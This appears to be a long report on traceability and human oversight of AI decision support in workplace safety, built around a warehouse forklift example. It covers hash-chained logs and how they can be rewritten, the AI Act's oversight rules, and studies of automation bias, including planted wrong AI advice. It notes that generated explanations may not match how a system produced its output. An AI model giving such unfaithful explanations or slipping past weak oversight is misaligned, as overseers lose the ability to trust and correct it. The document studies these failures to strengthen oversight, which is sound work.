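The investigator would follow these links backwards. The barrier came from the fitters' work on 21 October, which followed the manager's order. That order came from the review on 6 October, which used the recommendation and the manager's notes from Monday's walk. The recommendation came from the weekly analysis, which version 4.1 of the software ran using the scores and the alert threshold. A second branch leads from the barrier to the supervisor's check, which compared the barrier with the order.

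Software can be recorded as an agent in PROV, but this is a record-keeping convention and doesn't make the software accountable to anyone. Whoever draws the diagram must still decide on whose behalf the software acted, and the vendor and the employer might each say it acted for the other.

Derivation takes the most judgement. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting doesn't derive from that paint, although the painter used it in the same activity. Similarly, the manager may open the software's list but order a barrier purely because of what they saw on the walk. PROV requires some actual influence for a derivation but leaves it to others to determine whether there was any. In the warehouse, only the manager can say whether the list influenced the order, so the record needs the reasons in the manager's own words. None of the seven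 core links represents a reason, though users can extend the model with their own details.

PROV uses past-tense names for its links because provenance covers what has happened. January's retraining therefore can't appear as an activity yet, but it can appear as a plan, which PROV treats as an entity. In January, someone can compare the plan with what took place. If nobody made a plan or a decision, there is nothing to connect, so lines that lapse leave a gap in the diagram.

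### What chained hashes prove

A record is of little use if someone can quietly rewrite it after the accident. The usual defence is a chain of hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a different fingerprint. In a chained log, the system computes each new fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together:

new fingerprint = H(previous fingerprint, new entry)

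In a simplified example, the entries are the number of alerts at the dock door in three successive weeks. Each fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous one by three, adding the new entry and keeping the last two digits. Later, someone changes the second week's entry from 58 to 18.

| Week | Original entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 0 × 3 + 62 = 62 | 62 |
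| 2 | 58 | 62 × 3 + 58 = 244, so 44 | 62 × 3 + 18 = 204, so 04 |
| 3 | 61 | 44 × 3 + 61 = 193, so 93 | 4 × 3 + 61 = 73 |

The third week's entry is unchanged, but its fingerprint has changed from 93 to 73. Anyone who wrote down 93 at the time can tell that something earlier in the log is different. This toy fingerprint is easy to forge, because changing the third entry from 61 to 81 brings back 93. Real hash functions are designed so that finding such a substitute would take far more computing power than anyone has.

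Whoever controls the whole log can still alter an entry and recompute every later fingerprint so that the chain looks intact. They can also delete the most recent entries. Someone else therefore needs to receive the latest fingerprint regularly. In the warehouse, the system could email it every Monday to the workers' safety representative, who needs no access to the log. If anyone later changed or removed entries made before that Monday, the log would no longer match the emailed fingerprint.

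With such a copy outside, the chain is good evidence that nobody has changed the entries since, but not that they were true to begin with. The manager might write "drivers can't see people coming" when the real reason was money left in the barrier budget, or might sincerely believe it and be wrong because the near misses came from a wet floor. Hashing can't distinguish a lie or a mistake from the truth, so checking the reason takes interviews and a visit to the door.

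The hash chain also cannot show that an entry is missing if nobody made it. It fixes the order of the entries, but a manager can still write on Friday that the decision was made on Tuesday, and only a time stamp from outside the manager's control would expose that. CEN's draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is much more than the hash chain can guarantee.

### Where the trail breaks

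On 2 November, eleven days into the four weeks after the barrier went up, the vendor installed version 4.2. Alerts at the dock door had averaged 8.5 a day before the barrier (239 ÷ 28). They fell to three a day between the barrier and the update (33 in eleven days), then to about one and a half a day after the update (25 in seventeen days). The barrier may well explain the first drop, but the second could be because version 4.2 gives lower scores. Without the dates of both versions, the manager would credit the barrier with the whole decrease and might order more barriers as a result.

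Vendors of cloud software can update it without anyone at the warehouse noticing. In PROV's terms, versions 4.1 and 4.2 are separate entities, because the aspects that matter have changed. The employer can ask the vendor for notice of every change and save a few days of footage to run through both versions. If the same crossings score ten points lower in 4.2, the old threshold of 80 no longer picks out the same crossings.

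The same version of a language model can give different answers to the same question, because it builds its text piece by piece and the software normally picks each piece partly at random from the likely ones. If a manager asked for a risk assessment of the loading dock in October, an investigator who types in the same request in April may get a different list of hazards. The October decision can still be traced, but this depends on a saved copy of the draft, along with the request, any documents the manager attached and the model's version. It also helps to keep the manager's edits, since they are the best sign of what the manager considered.

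The explanation shown with a proposal may not reflect how the system produced it. Suppose the vendor uses a language model to write a sentence next to each proposal, and the one for the dock door reads "frequent close passes at speed". If the model had only the ranking and the name of the location, the sentence is a plausible guess, and speed may have contributed almost nothing to the scores. Asking a chatbot afterwards why it recommended something has the same weakness, because the answer is new text and need not match the process that produced the advice. The generated sentence still belongs in the record, under what the reviewer saw, because it may well have influenced the manager. It shouldn't be recorded as the reason for the output unless the vendor can show that it comes from the calculation.

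Chatbot advice often leaves no record of where it came from. One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) called the lack of traceability at his organisation a "significant issue", because people copied AI-generated content into their work without any traceable source. He blamed shadow IT, software that staff use without their employer's approval. This is only one person's account, but the same thing could easily happen in a safety office. A supervisor asks a chatbot on a private phone how far a barrier should stand from a forklift lane, and the answer ends up in the order as "1.2 m". If the figure is wrong, the investigator will be unable to tell where it came from. Banning chatbots would probably lead people to hide their use. An approved tool that saves its conversations, plus a line on the order form for the source of a figure, has a better chance of keeping the decision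 traceable.

The last break in traceability can happen without a mistake by anyone at the warehouse. If the scores and settings exist only on the vendor's servers, the employer's access depends on the contract. The vendor may delete old data or go out of business, or its lawyer may advise it to hand over nothing after an accident. A weekly export avoids most of these problems if the employer can read the files without the vendor's software. It also gives the employer a copy before anyone has a reason to change the data.

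### The logging standards

Two standards for AI logs are being developed. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 lays the technical foundations internationally, while the European EN 18229-1 ties such work to Article 12 of the AI Act. In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and EN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) had agreed on exceptional measures to make the key AI Act standards available by the end of 2026, but the catalogue entry for EN 18229-1 gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027.

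According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard gains its full legal effect only after the Commission checks that it reflects the AI Act accurately and has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the law. In October 2026, EN 18286, on quality management, became the first AI Act standard to have its reference published there, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports.

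According to *EU AI Act* (2025) by VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. These records are meant to help detect risks and significant modifications, let providers monitor their products after sale, and let deployers monitor operation. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, VDE lists minimum contents for the records, including the people responsible for verifying the results. It gives no such list for other systems.

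The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, comes closer to describing a decision record. A log entry can include a time, a source, a type of event, the data and a level of severity. The draft's examples of events include a user override, where a person departs from the system's output. People can also add notes by hand, so a manager could record their reasons in the log. But a log can meet the European draft's definition of traceability without those reasons, because the definition covers only how the system was functioning. An employer who buys a system with excellent logs will still have to arrange for managers to record their decisions and reasons.

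CEN's text for ISO/IEC 24970 acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and the European draft has a clause on continual reassessment. Both are sensible, since in the warehouse it might take an unexplained quiet day at the dock door before anyone thinks of logging camera failures.

The European draft also ties how long logs are kept to the kind of harm, separately from any legal minimum periods. If a hazardous situation can cause irreversible harm, the log must be kept until the harm can be identified and attributed. That may take days for a forklift collision, but damage from vibrating hand tools can take years to appear, and a log kept that long would cover much of one person's working life.

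### When the record is about the workers

Detailed records can turn into surveillance. The warehouse bought its cameras to find dangerous crossings, but the same footage shows who drove too fast, who took a long break and who stopped to talk to the union representative. If the firm keeps all of it for traceability, it has a record it can use to discipline workers, even if it didn't intend to create one. This can also make the warehouse more dangerous, because drivers who expect punishment will stop reporting near misses and learn where the cameras don't reach, and the next recommendation will be based on worse data.

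The employer and the workers' representatives can agree in writing to use the records only for accident investigation and prevention, and not for discipline. Such an agreement is worth having, but the records still exist. A new manager may interpret the agreement differently, and a court may order the firm to hand over the records anyway. People will also argue about exceptions, such as a driver who races through the dock for a bet.

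Pseudonyms reduce the temptation. The system replaces each driver's name with a code, and someone outside the line of command, perhaps the occupational physician, keeps the key. Pseudonyms protect small groups less than they seem to. Suppose two of the four night drivers work each night. Code D-17 appears on Monday, when A and B are working, and on Wednesday, when A and C are. Anyone with the rota can work out that D-17 is A. Changing the codes every night would prevent that inference, but with two drivers on shift, a guess would still be right half the time.

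Under the draft logging standard, as VDE describes it, governance schemes specify who can read, write or delete logs, and outsiders get access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. The warehouse could require both the manager and the safety representative to approve any search for an individual driver, and could log each search so that supervisors' use of the records is also traceable.

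The firm can delete footage without breaking the chain of hashes if it keeps the footage outside the log and puts only its hash in the chain. Removing an entry from the log itself would break the chain. For short items such as a name, the system should mix in a random number before it computes the hash, and delete that number together with the name. Otherwise someone could recover the name by hashing every name on the payroll until one matched.

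The most convincing reply is to record more detail about the decision-maker than about the worker. The record for the barrier includes the manager's name, the time of the decision to the minute and the reasons as quoted, but its only information about the drivers is that there were 61 alerts at a door. It doesn't need to identify them, because the choice between a barrier and a mirror doesn't depend on who was driving. Proposals about individuals, such as retraining one driver, do need more detail about the worker, and the firm could keep those records separately and for a shorter time.

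Safety managers are employees too, and may object that the record only moves the surveillance onto them. This objection is fair, especially if the system times how long they spend on each line. But the record is meant to trace decisions that they have the authority to make, and the Framework Directive protects them from penalties for their safety work. This protection also matters for the quality of the record, because a manager who fears the record will write reasons to satisfy a lawyer instead of to inform an investigator.

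Sometimes the worker is the one who needs the detail. A driver blamed by the firm for a collision may need the footage to show that a parked trailer blocked the sight line. The warehouse could delete footage after four weeks unless there has been an accident or a reported near miss, and let either the safety representative or the manager stop the deletion. Such a deadline doesn't work for vibration records, because the harm appears long afterwards. A worker may need their personal exposure record decades later to prove what caused the damage, and the occupational physician is better placed to hold it than the shift planner.

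## What counts as human oversight

Human oversight is the supervision of an AI system by people who can understand its output, reject it and stop its use. A signed decision record is not enough to establish oversight, because someone who can do none of these things can still sign it. For example, an investigator can learn from the record that the warehouse manager approved the barrier at the loading-dock door, but the approval does not show whether the manager knew enough to judge the barrier or could have rejected it.

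### In, on and over the loop

The usual terms for human oversight describe a person's position relative to the "loop" in which a system takes in data and produces output. A person in the loop approves each output before it takes effect. A person on the loop watches the system and steps in when needed. A person over the loop decides whether the organisation uses the system at all, for what purpose and with which settings.

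"Over the loop" is the least settled term. Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC) uses it in its *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020) for a supervisory role much the same as being "on the loop". Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), uses a separate term, "human in command", for the people who are ultimately responsible for a system and make the critical decisions about it.

The warehouse manager is in the loop for the weekly list, because each measure takes effect only after the manager accepts it. If the software lowered the forklifts' speed limit every Sunday unless the manager objected, the manager would be on the loop for that change. The person who signed the software contract and can cancel it is over the loop.

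In its non-binding guide, AESIA usually recommends keeping a person in the loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many outputs to approve. It describes oversight on the loop as happening after the system has acted, while a person can still reverse the action. Such oversight can correct a speed limit but can't undo a collision. Practice may be moving towards oversight on the loop, at least in software engineering. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* described being in the loop as today's default, and many expected to move onto the loop as their confidence grew.

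None of these positions guarantees control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that a person may influence one part of a process but not the part that matters most, or may have too little information to do more than press a button when a light comes on. Even someone with real influence may misjudge what the system can do. The manager could approve or reject every line on the list for a year without knowing that the strict alert setting keeps some dangerous crossings off it.

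### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets the oversight requirements for high-risk systems, a category that depends largely on what a system is for. Under the consolidated text of July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 14*), these systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider builds the necessary measures into the system, identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both.

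The article then lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | What overseers must be able to do | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the cameras score crossings and ignore damaged racks |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Ask why the top line has won in 50 of the past 52 weeks |
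| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Know that a score of 83 is not an 83% chance of a collision |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reject the retraining, or restore the old speed limit |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Switch off the software without letting the forklifts speed up |

Point (e) takes some thought even for software that only gives advice. Switching off the weekly list causes no harm that day, but the employer needs another way to find dangerous crossings the following week.

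*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the list as a loose collection of items. A stop button is very concrete, while "properly understand" is open to wide interpretation. The list has a separate item on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, but none on exhaustion or hindsight bias. The paper also notes that the list covers the system's output but not its input. That gap would matter in the warehouse, where a camera that goes offline for an afternoon makes a crossing look safer than it is.

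All five points concern what overseers are able to do. A provider can therefore satisfy all of them even if nobody at the firm that buys the system has time to use those abilities.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues start from the premise that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They define an overseer as effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The first condition is causal power, which means the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power is needed depends on the job. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough to be able to disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. A broken stop button and an objection that nobody ever acts on are both "pseudo-options". Halting a whole production line is unattractive but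 still a real option. The manager has causal power over the proposals on the list, because the fitters come when the manager orders a barrier.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a response, even if some things remain uncertain. The manager's weekly list comes without footage or error rates. The manager made up for that at the dock door by walking there on Monday, but had no reason to visit a crossing that was never on the list.

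Overseers have self-control if they can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. They can lose this ability if they lack sleep or if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. In the warehouse, the night supervisor is more at risk of losing it than the manager.

Finally, overseers need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce risk while giving other people's interests due weight. A manager whose bonus depends on how many pallets leave the dock has a reason to reject a barrier that slows loading. Sterz and colleagues warn of such conflicts of interest when the same person oversees a system and uses it to make decisions, as safety managers normally do.

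Oversight can be more or less effective, and the paper doesn't specify how effective it must be for a given job. It does state that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so if it would be unfair to hold the overseer responsible, the firm doesn't have an effective overseer.

### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for it, which they also apply to self-driving cars.

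Under the tracking condition, a decision-making system, which includes the people as well as the software, must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. We can test this by asking what would happen if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf. Similarly, suppose the warehouse cameras recognise people mainly by their high-visibility vests. The scores look right as long as everyone wears one. But if a visitor without a vest walks in front of a forklift, the score stays low, even though the reason for buying the software applies to visitors too.

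The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who can understand what it does and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The condition isn't met if these two kinds of understanding are split between two people. In the paper's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The warehouse has the same problem if the vendor's engineers know how many dangerous crossings the strict setting misses but leave safety to the customer, while the manager feels responsible for the floor but has never seen that figure.

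Under both accounts, the employer would therefore be at fault for leaving the manager without error rates. The accounts differ on a manager who knows the error rates but keeps the strict setting because fewer alerts look better in the monthly report. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while serving bad ends. For example, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, and culpable. By that reasoning, the warehouse software is also under meaningful human control. For Sterz and colleagues, however, oversight has failed because the manager's intentions don't fit the role.

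The four conditions and meaningful human control can also give different results when the manager is on holiday. If the software changes the speed limit while the manager is away and has no deputy, nobody meets the four conditions. Meaningful human control doesn't require anyone to be close to the event in time or place, so it could still exist if someone who understood the software had decided beforehand how far it could change the limit unattended, and accepted responsibility for the result. The four conditions are more useful for choosing and equipping an overseer, while tracking and tracing are more useful for checking whether anyone understands the whole arrangement.

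### From watching to intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes what overseers do during a shift as a four-step process, based on discussions at a 2025 research seminar. Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether to act and, if so, intervene. They then return to monitoring to see what changed.

In the warehouse, a supervisor might get three alerts from one crossing within ten minutes. The supervisor walks over, finds a stack of pallets hiding people from the drivers, and judges that someone could be hit before the end of the shift. Closing the crossing would hold up two lorries, so the supervisor has the pallets moved instead and checks whether the alerts stop.

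The same four steps take place in at least three layers. Real-time oversight means dealing with single outputs, as the supervisor just did. Systemic oversight, which the manager and the vendor would share, means reviewing results over days or weeks and changing the software, the training or the layout. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual duties, such as the duty to consult workers before installing cameras. Information has to pass between the layers. A supervisor who sees a near miss that triggered no alert can't change the threshold but can report the near miss to someone who can.

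The framework also lists what each activity depends on. Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that overseers notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires someone with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other, which could also happen to two shift supervisors who receive the same alert. These paper exercises are evidence that the template helps find gaps in a plan, but they did not test whether firms using it have fewer accidents.

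### The overseer's own job

People given an oversight role may not do what the plan expects. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops with twelve computer scientists and psychologists who had experience marking students' work. An AI system had graded two exercises with 41 answers each, and the participants had 20 minutes to oversee the results, about 15 seconds per answer.

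Most of the overseers began by re-marking every answer and comparing their grade with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt bored or useless. On reflection, they preferred to check where errors seemed most likely or most harmful, such as unusual answers, full or zero marks, and students who had narrowly failed. They wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other overseers and with the AI.

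When the groups designed their own screens, two of them left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade because it drew them back into marking. This is hard to reconcile with keeping a person in the loop, which requires approval of every output. Approving each of the warehouse's seven weekly proposals seems worth the effort. For hundreds of alerts, leaving out individual approval, as the two groups did, looks better. But the study was small and didn't test whether the new screens helped anyone catch more errors.

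Faas and colleagues interpret these results using a model from work psychology in which good jobs offer, among other things, autonomy over when and how to do the work. The participants were free to choose their method, but this helped them little while they were unsure what their duties were. A supervisor probably also needs both a clear statement of which risks to look for and some freedom in how to look.

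Occupational safety researchers also treat control over one's work as a health issue, and Schulte and colleagues list its loss as a possible harm of AI at work. This concerns the forklift drivers at least as much as the overseers. A manager who meets all four conditions can still send a driver to retraining because of scores the driver has never seen. If drivers can see and dispute their scores, they regain some control, and the manager may learn why everyone brakes late at the dock door.

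### Too fast or too many to review

Suppose a forklift is moving at three metres per second when someone steps out two metres ahead. A supervisor watching on a screen would have two thirds of a second to notice, decide and press a stop button. An automatic brake can react in time, but only if it doesn't need a person's approval first.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar system in aircraft, which steers a plane away from an imminent collision. Pilots can override it, but by default they defer to it in a split-second emergency. Their main responsibility is to check beforehand that the system will let them do their duty, and they depend on engineers and inspectors for much of that. If an engineer or inspector failed to do their part, that person may be responsible instead of the pilot.

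Human oversight of the forklift brake comes from the people who chose the trigger distance, tested it with a full load on a wet floor and decided who may switch it off. If nobody did these things, or nobody has checked the settings since, the brake has no meaningful human oversight, even if it works well. The employer can also reduce the need for the brake by putting a barrier between forklifts and pedestrians, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't safely mix with pedestrians. Measures near the top of the hierarchy of controls leave people less to oversee.

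A supervisor can receive too many alerts to check. Suppose the employer has one supervisor per shift handle the alerts from four warehouses like this one, all on the sensitive setting. That makes 4 × 219 = 876 alerts a day, or 292 per eight-hour shift. At two minutes each, the supervisor can check at most 240, and only by never taking a break. Whoever drew up the staffing plan therefore decided that nobody would oversee the other 52, of which four or five on average are real dangers.

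*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* reports that at companies using AI to write software, the work of checking also grows faster than people's capacity to do it. Sterz and colleagues suggest tools that select which outputs a person should review. This can help, but people could miss dangers in the alerts that the tools leave out, so someone should regularly check a sample of those alerts.

### The supervisor who can't stop the forklifts

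One night the software proposes installing a mirror at a crossing where people keep stepping out in front of forklifts. The supervisor thinks a mirror isn't enough and wants to close the crossing until morning. The supervisor may reject the proposal, but closing the crossing would interrupt production, and only the site's general manager, who is asleep, may do that.

The supervisor's right to reject the mirror is a pseudo-option for dealing with the danger, because people will keep crossing in front of the trucks that night whether the supervisor accepts or rejects it. This looks like oversight on paper, since the supervisor can override the output, as point (d) of Article 14 requires, and switch off the software, as point (e) requires. But the stop button in point (e) is for the AI system, and switching off a camera system doesn't stop a forklift.

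The arrangement may also affect how supervisors see their job. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. A supervisor who feels that way has little reason to look closely at the next alert.

Employers have good reasons not to let every supervisor shut down a site. They could instead let supervisors close a single crossing until someone senior has looked at it. This will delay lorries, and some closures will turn out to be unnecessary.

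### When an override removes a protection

An override can make a workplace more dangerous, although overrides are usually discussed as a safeguard against bad advice. For example, a manager might lift the software's speed limit at the dock to clear a queue of lorries, with the authority to do so and an understanding of what it means. There is therefore a case for requiring more justification to reject a safety measure than to accept one.

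The main argument is that buying an unnecessary safety measure costs far less than failing to prevent a serious injury. Suppose a barrier costs €5,000 and the employer values avoiding a serious injury at €1 million. The barrier is worth buying if it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing such an injury (5,000 ÷ 1,000,000), so it is still worth buying if the manager is 99% sure that it never will. People don't naturally reason this way when lorries are waiting, and having to write down a reason gives the manager a moment to reconsider.

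Requiring extra paperwork for rejections makes acceptance the easy choice. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that overseers who must file a report after every override may let an output they doubt stand when they can't think of a good explanation for overriding it. This is plausible, and it would be dangerous because proposed safety measures can do harm. A barrier may block a fire exit, and a cheap round of retraining can use up the money for something better. If managers must justify rejecting proposals but not accepting them, the firm's safety policy will gradually come to follow whatever the vendor's software proposes.

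Much of this disagreement comes from treating rejecting the software's advice and rejecting a protection as the same thing. Software can also propose removing a protection, such as the weekly rack inspection, because the cameras have produced no alerts.

| The software proposes | If the manager accepts | If the manager rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier at the dock door | People gain a protection | People go without it |
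| An end to rack inspections | People lose a protection | The inspections continue |

If only overrides required reasons, the manager could end the inspections with one click. It seems better to require extra justification whenever a decision leaves people less protected than the alternative would, whether or not the software recommended it. Replacing the barrier with a closed door would then need no extra justification, because the door protects people better. Requiring a short reason for every acceptance, as in the record for the barrier, would prevent people from accepting recommendations without any effort. AESIA also advises that systems record both the action they proposed and the action the person took, so nobody would need to fill in a separate form to show that an override happened.

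People will still disagree about which option is safer, especially when a measure moves the danger from one door to another. Raising the speed limit on the Friday before Christmas is an easy case. The manager should have to record the reason and set the hour when the limit comes back down.

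## How well people catch wrong advice

Rules about overrides only help if the reviewer notices that the advice is wrong. In the study closest to the decisions discussed here, the software and the expert agreed about every worker on the main question, so the expert had nothing to catch.

### 134 workers and one physician

*Application of large language models as decision support tools in occupational health* (Vella, Senia and colleagues, 2026) compared Perplexity Pro, a commercial language-model search tool, with an occupational physician at an Italian site that designs, builds and maintains electrical networks. The tool was used in its "Deep Research" mode. The physician had more than 20 years of experience and had looked after this company's workers for over three. Of about 200 employees, 134 took part, all of them men. Of the rest, 46 had not given consent and 20 had worked there for less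 than three years.

The software and the physician each listed the risks in eight job roles, drew up the medical checks for each role, and judged whether each worker was fit for the job.

| Task | Agreement | What only the physician included |
|---|---|---|
| Risks in eight job roles | 93% on average | Exposure to climate in five roles; liability for the safety of third parties in two roles that involve vehicles |
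| Medical checks for eight roles | Identical for two roles | Alcohol tests in two roles, drug tests in two, tetanus antibody tests in five |
| Fitness of 134 workers | 134 of 134 | Nothing |

(For warehouse workers the paper prints 86% agreement on risks, but its two lists differ by a single item, which makes about 95%.)

The software also reviewed the company's existing risk assessment and made some useful criticisms. For example, the assessment often gave protective equipment priority over measures such as ventilation, and included no noise or vibration readings.

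Wherever the table shows a difference, the software left out something that the physician included. Vella and colleagues attribute the missing medical checks to regulatory interpretation and knowledge of the site, and say that the software omitted nothing clinically relevant. That seems generous, because the two roles for which the software left out a drug test were heavy vehicle drivers and warehouse workers. A warehouse that relied on the software's list might never test its forklift drivers.

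### What a kappa of 1.00 means

Two raters will agree about some workers by chance, especially if most workers are fit. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The software and the physician both judged 96 workers fit, 27 fit with limitations, such as no heavy lifting, and 11 fit with prescriptions, which here always meant more frequent check-ups. If each had handed out these judgments at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed about this share of workers:

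(96 ÷ 134)² + (27 ÷ 134)² + (11 ÷ 134)² = 0.513 + 0.041 + 0.007 = 0.561

They actually agreed about all of them, so kappa is (1 − 0.561) ÷ (1 − 0.561) = 1.

Correcting for chance agreement matters more when agreement is imperfect. Software that classified every worker as fit would agree with the physician on 96 of the 134 workers, or 72%. The agreement expected by chance would also be 72%, so kappa would be 0.

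Kappa can be high despite dangerous errors because it counts disagreements without weighting them by the harm each could do. Suppose the software had cleared five of the 27 workers with limitations for every task. Observed agreement would be 129 ÷ 134 = 96.3%, chance agreement 58.0%, and kappa 0.91. That is "almost perfect" on the scale Vella and colleagues use, yet five men might be climbing ladders or lifting loads that could injure them.

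The result shows that the software could reproduce one physician's judgments from one company's records, but not that those judgments were right. Two other physicians discussed the cases with the first, but the study did not measure how often physicians agree. If the first physician misjudged a worker and the software made the same mistake, the study counted it as a success.

The software also worked only from documents. It could not examine anyone or visit a building site, so it could not find a bad back that nobody had recorded. The paper does not report whether the records included the physician's own findings or earlier restrictions. If they did, the software had much less to judge than its perfect score suggests. Neither rater found any of the 134 workers unfit, perhaps because all of them had held their jobs for at least three years. The study therefore contains no example of the judgment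 that matters most to a worker. It also included only one warehouse worker.

At least Vella and colleagues kept the two raters apart. In everyday use, a physician would probably see the software's judgment before signing. Agreement on all 134 workers could then mean that the physician examined everyone carefully and found the advice correct, or that the physician accepted it each time without checking. A low override rate is ambiguous in the same way. Distinguishing good advice from deference requires testing physicians on cases where the advice is known to be wrong.

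### Bad advice and missing advice

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that result from automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people make both kinds of error with older automated systems in settings such as aviation.

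The warehouse manager makes an error of commission by installing a mirror because the software proposed it, despite having seen that nobody looks up at that crossing. Walking past a bent storage rack because the software has raised no alert is an error of omission. A firm will find errors of omission harder to count, since the system has no output for the manager to accept or reject.

The gaps found in the Italian study would lead to errors of omission. A physician who started from the software's list of medical checks would see five or six sensible tests and would have to think of the drug test without help.

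People can also trust a system too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports on a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, in which an AI model was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure. The radiologists did no better on average when they saw the model's output, because they gave it too little weight. Safety managers who have seen ten false alarms about a door may also give too little weight to the next alert.

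### Experiments close to workplace safety

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given safety professionals deliberately wrong advice. The closest is a trial in occupational medicine, *Comparison of ChatGPT and Internet Research for Clinical Research and Decision-Making* (Weuthen, Otte and colleagues, 2025), which gave 56 German medical students and physicians up to three cases of occupational lung disease. One group could use ChatGPT, and the other used its normal sources, such as Google and medical websites.

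In the first case, a gardener's scan showed changes typical of asbestos exposure. The ChatGPT group named more substances that can cause such changes, an average of 2.5 compared with 1.8 in the other group. But only 7 of the 22 people in the ChatGPT group correctly decided to report a suspected occupational disease, compared with 14 of 19 in the other group. Weuthen and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT gave its users a definite yes or no, while the others had to decide for themselves.

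The third case shows the effect of wrong advice more clearly. A dental technician had a lung disease caused by beryllium, and participants had to choose the disease's official number from five options. ChatGPT regularly gave the wrong answer that none of the options was correct. One of the 15 ChatGPT users chose the right number, compared with 7 of the 13 participants in the other group. Even so, the ChatGPT group rated its own knowledge of occupational medicine significantly higher after the cases than before, while the other group did not.

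The comparison is not entirely fair to ChatGPT. By chance, the group without it included 14 physicians and the group with it only 6. The model also dates from early 2024, and today's models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, though how people respond to such mistakes may have changed much less.

AI can also help people find more hazards. Uddin, Albert and Tamanna (2024), in *Harnessing the power of ChatGPT to promote Construction Hazard Prevention through Design*, randomly assigned 162 engineering students to look for hazards with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it found about 40% more. The experiment did not measure whether students could recognise bad suggestions.

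*The Human Factor in Construction 4.0*, by Farooqui, Hassan and colleagues, reports a small survey from the summer of 2025. It asked 33 professionals in the US construction industry what they would do if digital safety planning conflicted with human judgment. About 65% said they would verify the information, and 35% said they would accept the system's output. Over 80% had more than 15 years of experience. People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are in practice, so the share who would accept the output may well be higher than 35%.

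### What happens with physicians

Medicine has better experiments. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that taught them to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

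Physicians who received error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those whose suggestions included planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference averaged 14 percentage points over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tracked how individual physicians changed their answers after seeing an AI system's. The 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each, then saw the system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

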